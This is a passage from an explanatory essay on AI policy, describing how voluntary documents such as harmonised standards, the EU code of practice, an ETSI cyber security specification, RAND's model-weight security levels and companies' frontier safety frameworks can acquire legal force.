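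It is too early to tell whether the Act makes models safer. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models for only four months, and Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on how voluntary and mandatory rules compare.

### How voluntary documents enter the law

Legislators rarely write technical details, so voluntary documents can later acquire legal force. In the EU this happens mainly through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it has met the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise.

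This route is barely available for AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for high-risk systems and that only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give developers the presumption of conformity.

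A coalition that wanted to influence these standards would need a suitable document. CoSAI's supply chain paper is labeled "Non-Standards Track", so it can't go to an official standards body. The OpenSSF signing format would be a better candidate because it is a specification that software can follow exactly. If a future European standard required signed models, developers could meet that requirement with existing free tools.

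The British government has tried a more direct route by writing a voluntary code for the cyber security of AI. It chose the code as the basis for a specification, TS 104 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives companies practical ways to follow the code. An ETSI specification is still voluntary, but a customer can write it into a contract.

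RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* entered the code of practice more quickly, two years after the draft appeared and one year after the final version. The code mentions it only as an example, so developers may use other guidance, but a developer that ignores RAND's security levels will probably have to explain to the AI Office what it used instead.

Company promises can also enter the law. The Frontier Model Forum says it played a key role in developing frontier AI frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. A company could then break the law by ignoring its own framework. But the vague wording that made a promise easy to sign can carry over into law, and a regulator will have little to enforce if the framework promises only "appropriate"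 security.
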